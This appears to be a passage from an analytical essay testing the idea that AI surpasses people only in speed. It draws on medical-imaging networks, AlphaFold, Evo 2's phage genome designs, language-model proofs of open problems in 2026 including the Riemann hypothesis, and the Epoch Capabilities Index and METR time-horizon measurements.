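Doctors had examined retinas for more than 150 years without noticing the difference between men's and women's. This is weaker evidence of a human limit than the 66 years in which professional Go hardly improved, because Go players were trying to find better moves, while doctors had no reason to look for a patient's sex in the eye. Still, years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage over beginners, before or after the training. Delavari and colleagues compare this with the sexing of day-old chicks, which was thought to take long experience. Once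 psychologists had identified and explained one telling feature, novices quickly did as well as professionals. Finding the feature may be harder than learning to use it, and in the retina people found it with the help of a network.

### Race in X-ray images

Networks can also predict a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally believed was almost impossible. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) used patients' self-reported race, which they treated as a social category distinct from genetic ancestry. Their networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays and 0.81 on mammograms.

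The researchers tested whether known differences between the groups could explain the result. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. When they removed bone-density information by dimming the brightest parts of the X-rays, the networks still scored about 0.95.

The researchers couldn't locate the signal in the image either. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that blanking out any one of nine squares left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. A network that received only the top middle square still scored 0.88. The researchers also filtered out the large shapes and kept only fine texture. The networks still predicted race well, although the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that some of these pictures were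 X-rays.

Later work suggests that much of the racial signal may come from how hospitals take the pictures. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites evidence that technical settings, such as the position from which the X-ray was taken, contribute a great deal. Very ill patients often have their X-rays taken in bed, so the position could be related to race if one group reaches hospital sicker than another. *RadDiff* (2026) concludes that the networks rely largely on such non-biological differences. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex accurately at more than one institution but did much worse on race, apparently because they were using other characteristics that correlated with race.

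Gichoya and colleagues anticipated this explanation. Their networks still worked when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine, so differences between hospitals or machines cannot be the whole explanation. Patients in the same hospital can still be X-rayed in different positions, though. The networks can do something radiologists cannot, but they may do it by detecting traces of hospital routine. A person with the hospital's records might find the same correlations.

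Retinal networks could have the same fault. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues altered images one attribute at a time and had a panel of experts interpret the changes that most affected a network's predictions. In photographs of the outside of the eye, a network meant to detect low haemoglobin responded to eye make-up. But in retinal photographs, the panel found physiologically plausible differences between the sexes that were previously unknown. These differences, and the features that Delavari and colleagues confirmed on new patients, make it likely that at least part of the retinal signal is anatomical.

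### Learning from sequences that evolution wrote

A model trained on protein or genome sequences learns from data that no human composed. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Random mutations keep changing the chain, but organisms whose proteins stop working tend to leave no descendants. The sequences in living things therefore record changes that did little harm.

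AlphaFold uses this record to predict a protein's shape. If a positively charged amino acid touches a negatively charged one in the folded protein, a mutation that reverses one charge may spoil the fold unless another mutation reverses the other. The two positions therefore tend to change together across many related species, which is evidence that they touch, even if they are far apart in the chain. AlphaFold learned to turn such evidence into a complete shape by training on more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out, often over months or years. In a blind test in 2020, its second version was about as accurate as laboratory methods for most of the proteins. Scientists had been working on the problem for around 50 years. In 2024, Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared in the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for solving most of it.

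Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute in California, applies next-token prediction to DNA. DNA has only four letters, so a model that gives each an equal chance has a penalty of log 4, or about 1.39. Evo 2 lowers that penalty by learning which sequences occur in nature, and it trained on about nine trillion letters. Researchers can use it to judge a mutation without telling it what the gene does. They compare the probability it gives the normal sequence with the probability it gives the altered one. A large fall suggests that the mutation is harmful, because sequences like the altered one seldom survive evolution.

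The model can also write new DNA. According to McCarty in *AI-Designed Phages*, its designs for a yeast chromosome and small bacterial genomes at first existed only on a computer. In 2025, researchers tried a more demanding experiment with ΦX174, a virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*. Its genome is only 5,386 letters long, but its 11 genes partly overlap, so changing one letter can affect two genes. The researchers gave Evo models extra training on related viruses, supplied a short piece of the ΦX174 genome and had the models write the rest. According to Watanabe (2026), the team tested 285 complete genomes in bacteria, and 16 of them (5.6 per cent) produced working viruses. Several differed enough from every known virus to count as new species.

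Phages are commonly classed as separate species if their genomes differ by more than 5 per cent, or about 270 letters in a genome of this length. If one random change in five were fatal, 270 random changes would leave a working virus about once in 10^26 attempts, because 0.8^270 is about 10^−26. The models must have learned a great deal about which changes can occur together. In *Science*, King (2026), who worked on the experiment, concludes that the models capture evolutionary constraints well enough to produce complete genomes unlike those seen in nature.

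However, a program that recombined pieces of related viruses would also do far better than random change, because every piece has already survived natural selection. A reviewer of the preprint, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, objected that it didn't compare Evo with simpler methods and that Evo's designs seemed to stay close to natural sequences. The 16 viruses are good evidence that Evo learned constraints that no biologist could write down in full, but weaker evidence that it can go far beyond what evolution has already produced.

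### Applying the three tests

The time test is hard to apply to so much data. A colour photograph reduced to 300 by 300 pixels still consists of 270,000 numbers. A person reading one number a second without sleeping would need more than 15,000 years to go once through the 1.8 million photographs that Poplin and colleagues used for training. Reading Evo's nine trillion letters at ten a second would take nearly 30,000 years. A large institute could divide up the reading, so this part of the advantage is one of speed and the number of readers. But its staff would also have to notice thousands of faint patterns and weigh them correctly. So far people have managed about 66 per cent by eye and 78 per cent with measurements.

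Laboratories can already work out a protein's shape by experiment, so AlphaFold's results are compatible with the thesis that AI can exceed human intelligence only in speed. AlphaFold's method is a better objection to that thesis, because no person can tell a protein's shape by looking at its sequence, and specialists had worked with computers for decades without producing a program that could reliably predict the shape from the sequence.

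None of these systems clearly passes the information test. A bat uses echoes that people can't hear, but an ophthalmologist can look at the same photograph as the network, and anyone can read the letters of a genome. The filtered X-rays are a partial exception, because human eyes can't make out such faint texture, though a person could read the pixel values from a table. The systems' advantage is mostly that they can infer more from information that people also have.

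The evidence from the concept test is mixed. People learned the five retinal features as readily as grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's concepts, so those features aren't beyond human understanding. Whatever else raises a network's accuracy to 97 per cent may not be a concept in the ordinary sense. It could be the sum of many weak clues, each simple enough to explain, but too many for anyone to hold in mind. Korot and colleagues suggest that doctors may never be able to identify all the features involved. Researchers have found patterns inside Evo 2 that correspond to things biologists already knew, such as the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of a gene. But researchers most easily recognise patterns they already have names for.

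### Whether these systems are only instruments

One might object that these systems are instruments rather than intelligent. A telescope lets astronomers see moons that are invisible to the unaided eye, but nobody thinks the telescope is more intelligent than the astronomer. A network that classifies retinal images can't do anything else, and it doesn't understand what an eye is. Mengaldo (2024) defends a related view in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, that human reasoning remains vital to scientific discovery even when AI helps.

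The retinal network differs from a telescope in that it interprets a picture doctors already have, whereas a telescope supplies new information and leaves the interpretation to the astronomer. A radiologist who glances at an X-ray and suspects pneumonia is also recognizing a pattern learned from thousands of examples, and may be unable to say exactly which details prompted the suspicion. People usually count this as expertise. If it is part of human intelligence, it is hard to explain why a machine's ability to do the same with patterns no expert has noticed should not count toward its intelligence.

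But a radiologist's expertise goes beyond recognising patterns. A doctor who realised that a diagnosis of low haemoglobin depended on eye make-up would discard it at once, because doctors know what haemoglobin and make-up are. The network lacked this knowledge and kept using the clue until people found it. These systems are therefore far too narrow to count as quality superintelligence. Still, speed is not a machine's only possible advantage, since even a faster doctor would not have seen the patient's sex in the photograph.

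In *Explainable AI* (2026), Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo propose that scientists study systems that outperform them and extract the causes behind the systems' predictions, much as Delavari and colleagues did on a small scale. If this always worked, people would eventually catch up with each system.

People did much of the work in these studies, as a defender of the speed-only thesis can also point out. They built the cameras, recorded each patient's sex and decided to ask whether it was visible in the retina. Laboratories determined the protein structures from which AlphaFold learned. In the phage experiment, people chose the virus, decided which designs to build and found the 16 that worked. No system in these studies chose its own problem, so none of them did science alone. But the systems didn't get their skill from the people who supplied the labels, since a clerk can record a patient's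 sex without knowing how male and female retinas differ.

For the same reason, these systems are not human-derived AI in the sense used here, so they don't directly test whether a machine that imitates people inherits their limits. They do test whether the training procedure imposes those limits. Evo 2 learned by next-token prediction, as a chatbot's base model does, and acquired abilities that no biologist has. Next-token prediction therefore doesn't confine a model to human abilities, and if a chatbot's base model is confined to them, the cause must be in the text it was trained on. But that text also contains gene sequences and measurements. A reader could learn more from these than the people who wrote them down knew, as with Brahe's records of Mars.

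## Mathematical problems solved by language models in 2026

Language models solved several famous open problems in mathematics during 2026, and in November one model helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for 167 years. These models were first trained on human writing, so their results are a more direct test of the speed-only thesis than those of AlphaGo Zero or the retinal networks. The models can't have copied the solutions, because nobody had solved these problems before. But they may have done only what mathematicians would have done with more time.

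### From test questions to open problems

Developers used to measure models' mathematical ability mainly with problems that had known answers. One of the hardest collections is Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between the best models.

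In 2026 language models also began solving problems that no person had solved. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* dates the change to May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*. The model found arrangements with more pairs than his conjecture allowed. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that in July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude Fable 5 had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. That conjecture, which dates from 1939, held that a certain kind of polynomial map can always be reversed by another polynomial map.

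In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. In September it announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down in finite time. OpenAI's model proved that such a flow can break down when a suitable outside force acts on the fluid. *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (Guillen, 2026) calls this a blow-up "with forcing". The prize rules allow a smooth force that fades quickly enough, so a forced breakdown can count as a solution, but it doesn't settle whether a flow can break down without an outside force.

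Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had just announced a similar result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Buckmaster gave considerable credit to earlier ideas by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. He also accused an OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, of pressing him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Bubeck called the allegations false. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes than OpenAI's.

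On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results from a model it had not made public. The Next Web counts 722 manuscripts, Understanding AI counts 706 significant results, and Bumiller's *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* reports more than 350 findings. Three weeks later the company announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, and a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It published the first two. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that five physicists are deciding what to do with the third, which is 1,147 pages long, so for now readers have only OpenAI's word that it is correct.

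### What a Lean proof establishes

Nobody could quickly read all of this, so mathematicians have come to depend on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check them. For example, someone might want to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, a number is even if it is the sum of some whole number and itself. Given *a* = *m* + *m* and *b* = *n* + *n*, the writer supplies the number *m* + *n* and a proof that adding it to itself gives *a* + *b*. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from fixed logical rules. The check is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

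A proof can pass the kernel and still mislead people. The writer might have added an assumption, or changed a definition so that the statement proved is no longer the famous theorem. The kernel might also have a bug. Hindustan Times explains that programmers guard against this by writing versions of the kernel in several languages, since a mistake in one is unlikely to recur in another.

A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported in October that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is probably true, but checking the code doesn't show that the paper's argument, which people have been trying to read, is correct.

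### Gowers's argument from speed

The British mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) in August, a few days after OpenAI announced its ten results. One of them was the first example of a non-sofic group, a system of symmetries that finite rearrangements cannot approximate. Another was a proof in Ramsey theory. If every two people at a party are either acquaintances or strangers, any six guests include three mutual acquaintances or three mutual strangers. The proof shows that with *k* kinds of relationship instead of two, the number of guests needed to guarantee three who all have the same relationship to one another grows faster than any exponential function of *k*. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see this proved in his lifetime.

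He nevertheless argued that models were not yet better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because if they were, their speed would have produced far more results. For example, suppose a good mathematician settles one important problem a year, and a company runs a thousand copies of an equally able model at fifty times human speed. The company should settle about a thousand such problems a week, but OpenAI had announced ten.

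Gowers's argument also suggests that the models' abilities differed from human ones in more than speed. A mathematician who was merely fast would be good at everything mathematicians are good at, but these models still had some limitation, even though they had solved problems that defeated the best people in the field. The argument assumes that companies tried the models on many problems and published the results. A model too expensive to try on more than a few dozen problems would also have produced no flood of solutions.

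Gowers then considered whether models are particularly good at finding counterexamples. They could also prove difficult statements, but nearly all of their most famous successes, including the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures and the two August results, were counterexamples. He pointed out that a counterexample is harder to define than it seems. Ivan Vinogradov proved in 1937 that every odd number beyond some point is a sum of three primes. Formally, he refuted the claim that exceptions continue for ever by showing that there is a number *N* after which they stop. But nobody would call *N* a counterexample, because the difficulty was in proving that every odd number after it is a sum of three primes.

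If models did have this strength, there are two likely reasons. Someone who proposes a counterexample can often test it and try again, which suits a system that makes many attempts. And people who believe a conjecture may spend their careers trying to prove it rather than disprove it, much as Go players trusted what their teachers had told them.

Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that hundreds of long-standing problems had been solved since September, so the flood of solutions that Gowers had noted was missing had arguably begun. The results also included major proofs, which a special talent for counterexamples can't explain. One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and the Kakeya result was also a proof.

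Solving many problems doesn't show that language models match people at every part of mathematics. Outsiders don't know how many problems the models tried and failed to solve. Mathematicians also choose questions, build theories and explain their work to one another, and the models' explanations have been very poor.

### The Riemann hypothesis and Alpöge's account of the proof

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function,

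ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

For *s* greater than 1, this sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − *p*^(−*s*)), for each prime *p*, so the function contains information about the primes. Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. His hypothesis is that, apart from a well-understood set, every point where the function equals zero has a real part of 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that these real parts all stay below some number less than 1.

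The zeros of the Riemann zeta function control how far the number of primes can differ from a smooth estimate. Datta (2026) notes in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that there are 78,498 primes below a million, and that Carl Friedrich Gauss's formula predicts about 78,627. The difference is 129. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the difference for primes up to *x* can't exceed √*x* × log *x* / (8π) for *x* above 2,657. For a million, that limit is about 550.

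On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note in which he claimed to have proved the hypothesis and a generalised version of it. He released the proof only as Lean code, which ran to about 17 million lines. A version in ordinary prose had come to more than 250,000 pages. He called it slop, and its first theorem began with the statement that a number other than 1/2 is either larger or smaller than 1/2.

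Alpöge describes the work as a collaboration in which Claude took the lead towards the end. He says he combined two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, then guided the work to a similar situation involving the actual primes, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. He admits he has little mastery of one of the main subjects the proof draws on, the theory of automorphic forms (functions with a great deal of symmetry) on larger groups. For the parts where Claude was the expert, he was paraphrasing a summary Claude had written, and he warns that some of it might make no sense.

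His main example of Claude's contribution starts from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov counted the solutions of an equation in a finite number system by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats. If it has a zero repeated *m* times at each of *N* solutions, then *mN* is at most *d*, so *N* is at most *d*/*m*. For example, if the degree is 1,000 and each zero is repeated 10 times, there are at most 100 solutions. Forcing more repeats without raising the degree much gives a tighter limit.

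Calculus can detect a repeated zero because the derivative is also zero there, but there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers. Alpöge says he and Claude replaced the repeats with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one automorphic form into another with different symmetries. Each lift serves as one more repeat. For a sum over primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of about √*X* lifts, or about 1,000 for primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

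The project took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November, and drew on the work of OpenAI's models. Alpöge recognised one argument in OpenAI's releases as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros, and he credits the company with good taste in choosing what to publish.

Anyone can check the Lean code, but this division of credit rests on the account of an employee of Anthropic, which makes Claude. He released the proof a day after the company's stock-market debut, though he says the cynical explanation of the timing is false. An earlier Anthropic paper on the zeros of the zeta function went further, listing Claude as its author and crediting people with posing the problem, guiding the investigation and communicating the result. That description of who did what also comes from the company.

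### How mathematicians checked 17 million lines

The day after the announcement, the Lean community, including the volunteers who maintain Lean's main library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) bases this confidence on four criteria that the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, had published eight days before anyone saw the proof.

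1. **The formal statement has to be the Riemann hypothesis.** Alpöge used the definition already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined.
2. **The code has to compile.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same raw proof file.
3. **The code has to prove that statement and not a disguised variant.** Volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only Mathlib's statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
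4. **The proof has to be valid.** Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the raw proof file. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein reports his own checks of the proof, run at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems and found no errors.

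Some checks were still running when the communities published their statement. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formal mathematics, was still waiting for one of them the next day. Maier notes that the generalised result covers only Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. Mathematicians often use the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for wider families of functions.

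On 25 November Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein found that six kernels accepted it, so people no longer have to trust Anthropic to believe the theorem. Five more days of work had cut the proof to less than half a per cent of its original length, which makes a hidden error even less likely and leaves people far less code to study.

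### Whether the ideas are new

Rubinstein has also written a guide to the proof for the zeta function alone, a 265-page working draft prepared with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two estimates that follow from published theorems. The guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory but proves none of them outright, so it doesn't prove the inequality. It states which parts it takes from the Lean code.

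Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that Rubinstein explains the basic argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct mathematical objects that are divisible by high powers of primes yet limited in size. For example, a whole number divisible by 2^10 is either zero or at least 1,024 in size, so if an argument shows that such a number is smaller than 1,024 in size, it must be zero. In the proof, the conflict between divisibility and size eventually yields estimates with the exponent 1/2 that the Riemann hypothesis requires.

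The argument connects the primes with elliptic curves (a type of cubic equation) and theta functions. None of these is new to the subject, and Riemann used a theta function as early as 1859. Mathematicians have long used the trick with divisibility and size to prove that certain numbers aren't solutions of any polynomial equation. The length √*X* also has a precedent, because the best number of repeats in Stepanov's method is about the square root of the size of the number system. So much of the proof seems to combine known ideas in a new way. The best candidate for a new idea is the use of a long chain of theta lifts in place of repeated zeros.

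Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, said in March that mathematicians value the problem partly because a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The proof might be an example of such a connection. If connecting known areas in a new way counts only as recombination, so does much of the best human mathematics.

Experts have said more about the importance of the result than about where its ideas came from. Jonathan Keating of Oxford, who had not expected to see even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime, called the new result "several orders of magnitude more shocking". His colleague James Maynard told *Nature* that it could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people properly understand it, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change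 Everything*. The Lean and Mathlib communities looked forward to explanations of its "new ideas", but had certified only that it was correct. Nobody has yet worked through the whole argument closely enough to tell which ideas are new.

Guillen had argued in September that language models should be seen as a cultural technology, a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated. He took Buckmaster's reliance on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa as support for this view. The Riemann proof partly fits the view, since it relies on many published theorems. But Newton also relied on what others had accumulated, and the view does little to explain how much a system adds when it selects and combines what others have written.

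### A human manuscript of 940 pages

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a draft by Alessandro Masullo that proposes a different proof. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that Masullo began looking for it in the first year of his doctorate, nearly twelve years ago, and used no AI. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had been reading the manuscript for months and thought it was going well. They had planned another year of work before announcing anything.

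Within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in Masullo's proof. Vakil added a note that he makes no claim about whether even the strategy is sound. Page 522 of the manuscript still contains a reminder to state and prove the main theorems about the position of the zeros. If the proof were correct, it would show that an unaided person could solve the problem, and it would prove more than Alpöge's because it covers a wider family that includes the Dirichlet functions.

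Number theorists also have reason for caution because an earlier attempt by Masullo on the same problem didn't hold up, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Masullo considers the new draft far from ready. At the end of November it was still incomplete, with known gaps, so it is not yet evidence that people could have proved the hypothesis without AI, though its failure wouldn't show that they couldn't have.

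### A proof that doesn't explain

Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at New York University whom Alpöge thanks in his note, told Quanta that the purpose of mathematics is to answer "why?" and that this proof "doesn't answer it at all". He said that symbols form a valid proof if they follow the rules, but that manipulating symbols isn't the goal. He also found nonsensical statements in the note. Conrad called it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it, and Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal said Alpöge should have written an intelligible account first.

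Guillen had already made a similar point about mathematics in general. He follows the mathematician Bill Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that besides proving theorems, mathematicians absorb one another's proofs and find new uses for them, which makes the next discoveries possible. On this view, knowing for certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true adds little by itself, because nearly everyone already believed it.

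Alpöge partly agrees. He describes the release as one step, says he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly, and expects others to find much simpler versions soon. His prediction was largely correct, since Rubinstein's first draft appeared within one day and Sernau's shorter proof within five. Root.cz also mentions two longer accounts in ordinary mathematical language, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI systems did much of the work on them, and no person has independently reviewed them in full. Radziwiłł was right about the proof as Alpöge released it, but the lack of explanation may be temporary.

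The proof of the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any map, is a historical parallel. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked nearly 2,000 cases. Many mathematicians disliked the proof because nobody could check it by hand, but people had devised the strategy and understood why those cases were enough. By Alpöge's own account, the computer also supplied part of the strategy for his proof.

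The dispute matters to the speed-only thesis mainly because explaining a proof is a different ability from finding one. A human mathematician who finds a proof can normally explain its main idea. Claude helped find this one and then wrote 250,000 pages that its collaborator considered unreadable. We would not expect a human mathematician who merely thought faster to be so good at finding proofs and so bad at explaining them.

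### Volume, endurance and new ideas

Several advantages contributed to the models' results, and the outcome of the time test differs among them. One advantage is volume, since a company can run many copies of a model on many problems at once. A release of 700 results might therefore represent what many mathematicians could have done over many years. The same applies to knowledge. No one person has mastered all the ingredients of the Riemann proof that Maier lists from across number theory, but there are specialists in each. Claude supplied expertise in automorphic forms that Alpöge lacked, and a human expert might have supplied it too.

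Endurance is the ability to continue a very long argument without giving up or making a fatal mistake. A person who could write 100 correct lines of Lean a day would need more than 460 years to write 17 million lines, but about two years to write the 76,000 lines of the shorter version. Most of the original length was therefore unnecessary, and a person who knew the argument could write it out. Claude may have needed the long version to find the short one, though.

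New ideas are the hardest to assess. Alpöge and Claude worked for about six weeks. A defender of the speed-only thesis can say that Claude did the work of a few very long human careers, because six weeks at a thousand times human speed is more than a century of thought, and many copies working together would multiply that. But number theorists as a group have spent far more than a century's work on primes and the zeta function. Many of them were trying to solve this same problem, whereas eye doctors never looked for a patient's sex in the retina.

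The 167 years make the human failure look worse than it was. The theory of theta lifts dates only from the second half of the twentieth century, so nobody could have found this proof for most of that time. OpenAI's relevant results had been public for only six weeks when the proof was finished, and mathematicians starting from them without any AI might also have succeeded eventually. Thirty-five days before the announcement, Tao guessed that a proof might come around 2050 and said it needed something beyond current AI. He was wrong about the date, but his guess implies that he thought the problem could be solved.

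Speed alone is also a poor explanation of how anyone finds a proof like this, because even a millionfold speed-up barely extends a blind search. Claude must have judged well which directions were worth trying. The result doesn't show whether that judgement was better than a good mathematician's or no better but applied faster. Alpöge's guidance makes this even harder to tell, because he chose the problem and the starting point. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to a very skilled jockey on a very fast horse.

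OpenAI's disproof of the exponential time hypothesis bears on how much can be gained from speed alone. Under the hypothesis, the work needed to solve a standard kind of logic puzzle with *n* yes-or-no variables must grow exponentially with *n*. If it is false, there is a method for which adding 100 variables only doubles the work, and there are others that do even better on large enough puzzles. On such puzzles, a better method would save more time than any fixed increase in speed. However, experts have only begun to study the result, and such methods can be far too slow in practice on puzzles of ordinary size.

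None of these results passes the information test, because the models worked from mathematics that anyone can read. It is unclear whether any passes the concept test. Rubinstein could state his thirteen hypotheses in classical terms, which suggests that people can grasp the concepts the main argument requires. But a reader could understand all thirteen without seeing why they are true, and Rubinstein relies on the Lean code to justify them.

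Extensions of the proof may give better evidence, because people and models can now start from the same published argument. On 29 November the organisation Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a further family of zeta functions. Its Lean code passes the checks, but it assumes three published theorems without proof, and nobody has confirmed that the code states them correctly.

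## Tests with a human score, and the skills evolution favoured

Mathematical ability did little for our ancestors' survival, so people may be unusually easy to surpass at mathematics. If human data caps AI's abilities more generally, progress on broad tests should slow as models approach the human level, and models should have the most trouble surpassing people at skills that evolution refined over a long time.

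### Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers run on each new model, are a poor way to look for a ceiling on AI ability because no model can score above 100 per cent. Epoch AI addresses this problem with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number per model. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's index to its expected score. If a model with an index of 140 would score 50 per cent on a benchmark and one with 150 would score 88 per cent, then one with 160 would score 98 per cent and one with 170 would score 99.8 per cent. Progress on that benchmark would seem to have stopped, even though each model's index was ten points higher than the last.

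The index has no maximum and its units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. According to Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, the best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Epoch AI's model comparison page, *Claude Opus 4.5*, gives the best score as 173. The difference may only reflect timing, since Epoch recalculates scores as it adds results.

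Epoch AI found that the best score on the index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and that it has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September that year. Between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2, it rose by 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 points a year.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied progress inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. Globaia reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, improved on the company's own version of the index by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since then. METR guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80 per cent of this speed-up. However, the speed-up falls from 1.9 times to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

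Epoch calculates the index only for AI models, so it doesn't show where the human level is. But the index kept rising in recent years as models overtook people, including specialists, on many benchmarks. This is evidence against a ceiling at the level of one person. It is much weaker evidence against a higher ceiling, such as the limit of what humanity as a whole could work out. Nearly every benchmark question has an answer that somebody already knows, so a limit that high might not have affected these scores yet.

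The index provides some evidence that imitation has a limit. Models that don't reason at length before answering have improved by only 6 points a year since September 2024. These models depend more on what they learned from human text, so imitation alone may be improving models less than other training does. But developers have also focused much of their effort on reasoning models, which could explain the other models' slower progress just as well.

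### Time horizons

METR measures AI systems' ability in hours of human work. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates each system's chance of success to the time people needed. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. If *t* is the human time and *h* is the horizon, the predicted chance of success is

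1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a system with a horizon of eight hours has an 80 per cent chance on a two-hour task and a 20 per cent chance on a 32-hour one.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Globaia gives a doubling time of 129 days from 2023 onward and a longest horizon of about 17 hours in April 2026. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Measuring a horizon requires tasks long enough that a system starts to fail, and METR has too few of these for the newest systems.

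The two measures agree well. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. A rise of 14 points a year therefore implies a doubling every 130 days.

An eight-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI system works on them. METR reports that AI systems are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. This is largely because they take fewer steps, since they can often write a program in one go and need to look up less. Faster machines can't explain the growth in horizons, because older language models also wrote much faster than people but failed at tasks that take a person an hour. Running more copies of a system wouldn't help much either, because METR chooses tasks that are hard to divide into independent parts, and it counts a thousand one-hour problems as one-hour tasks rather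 than as a single thousand-hour task.

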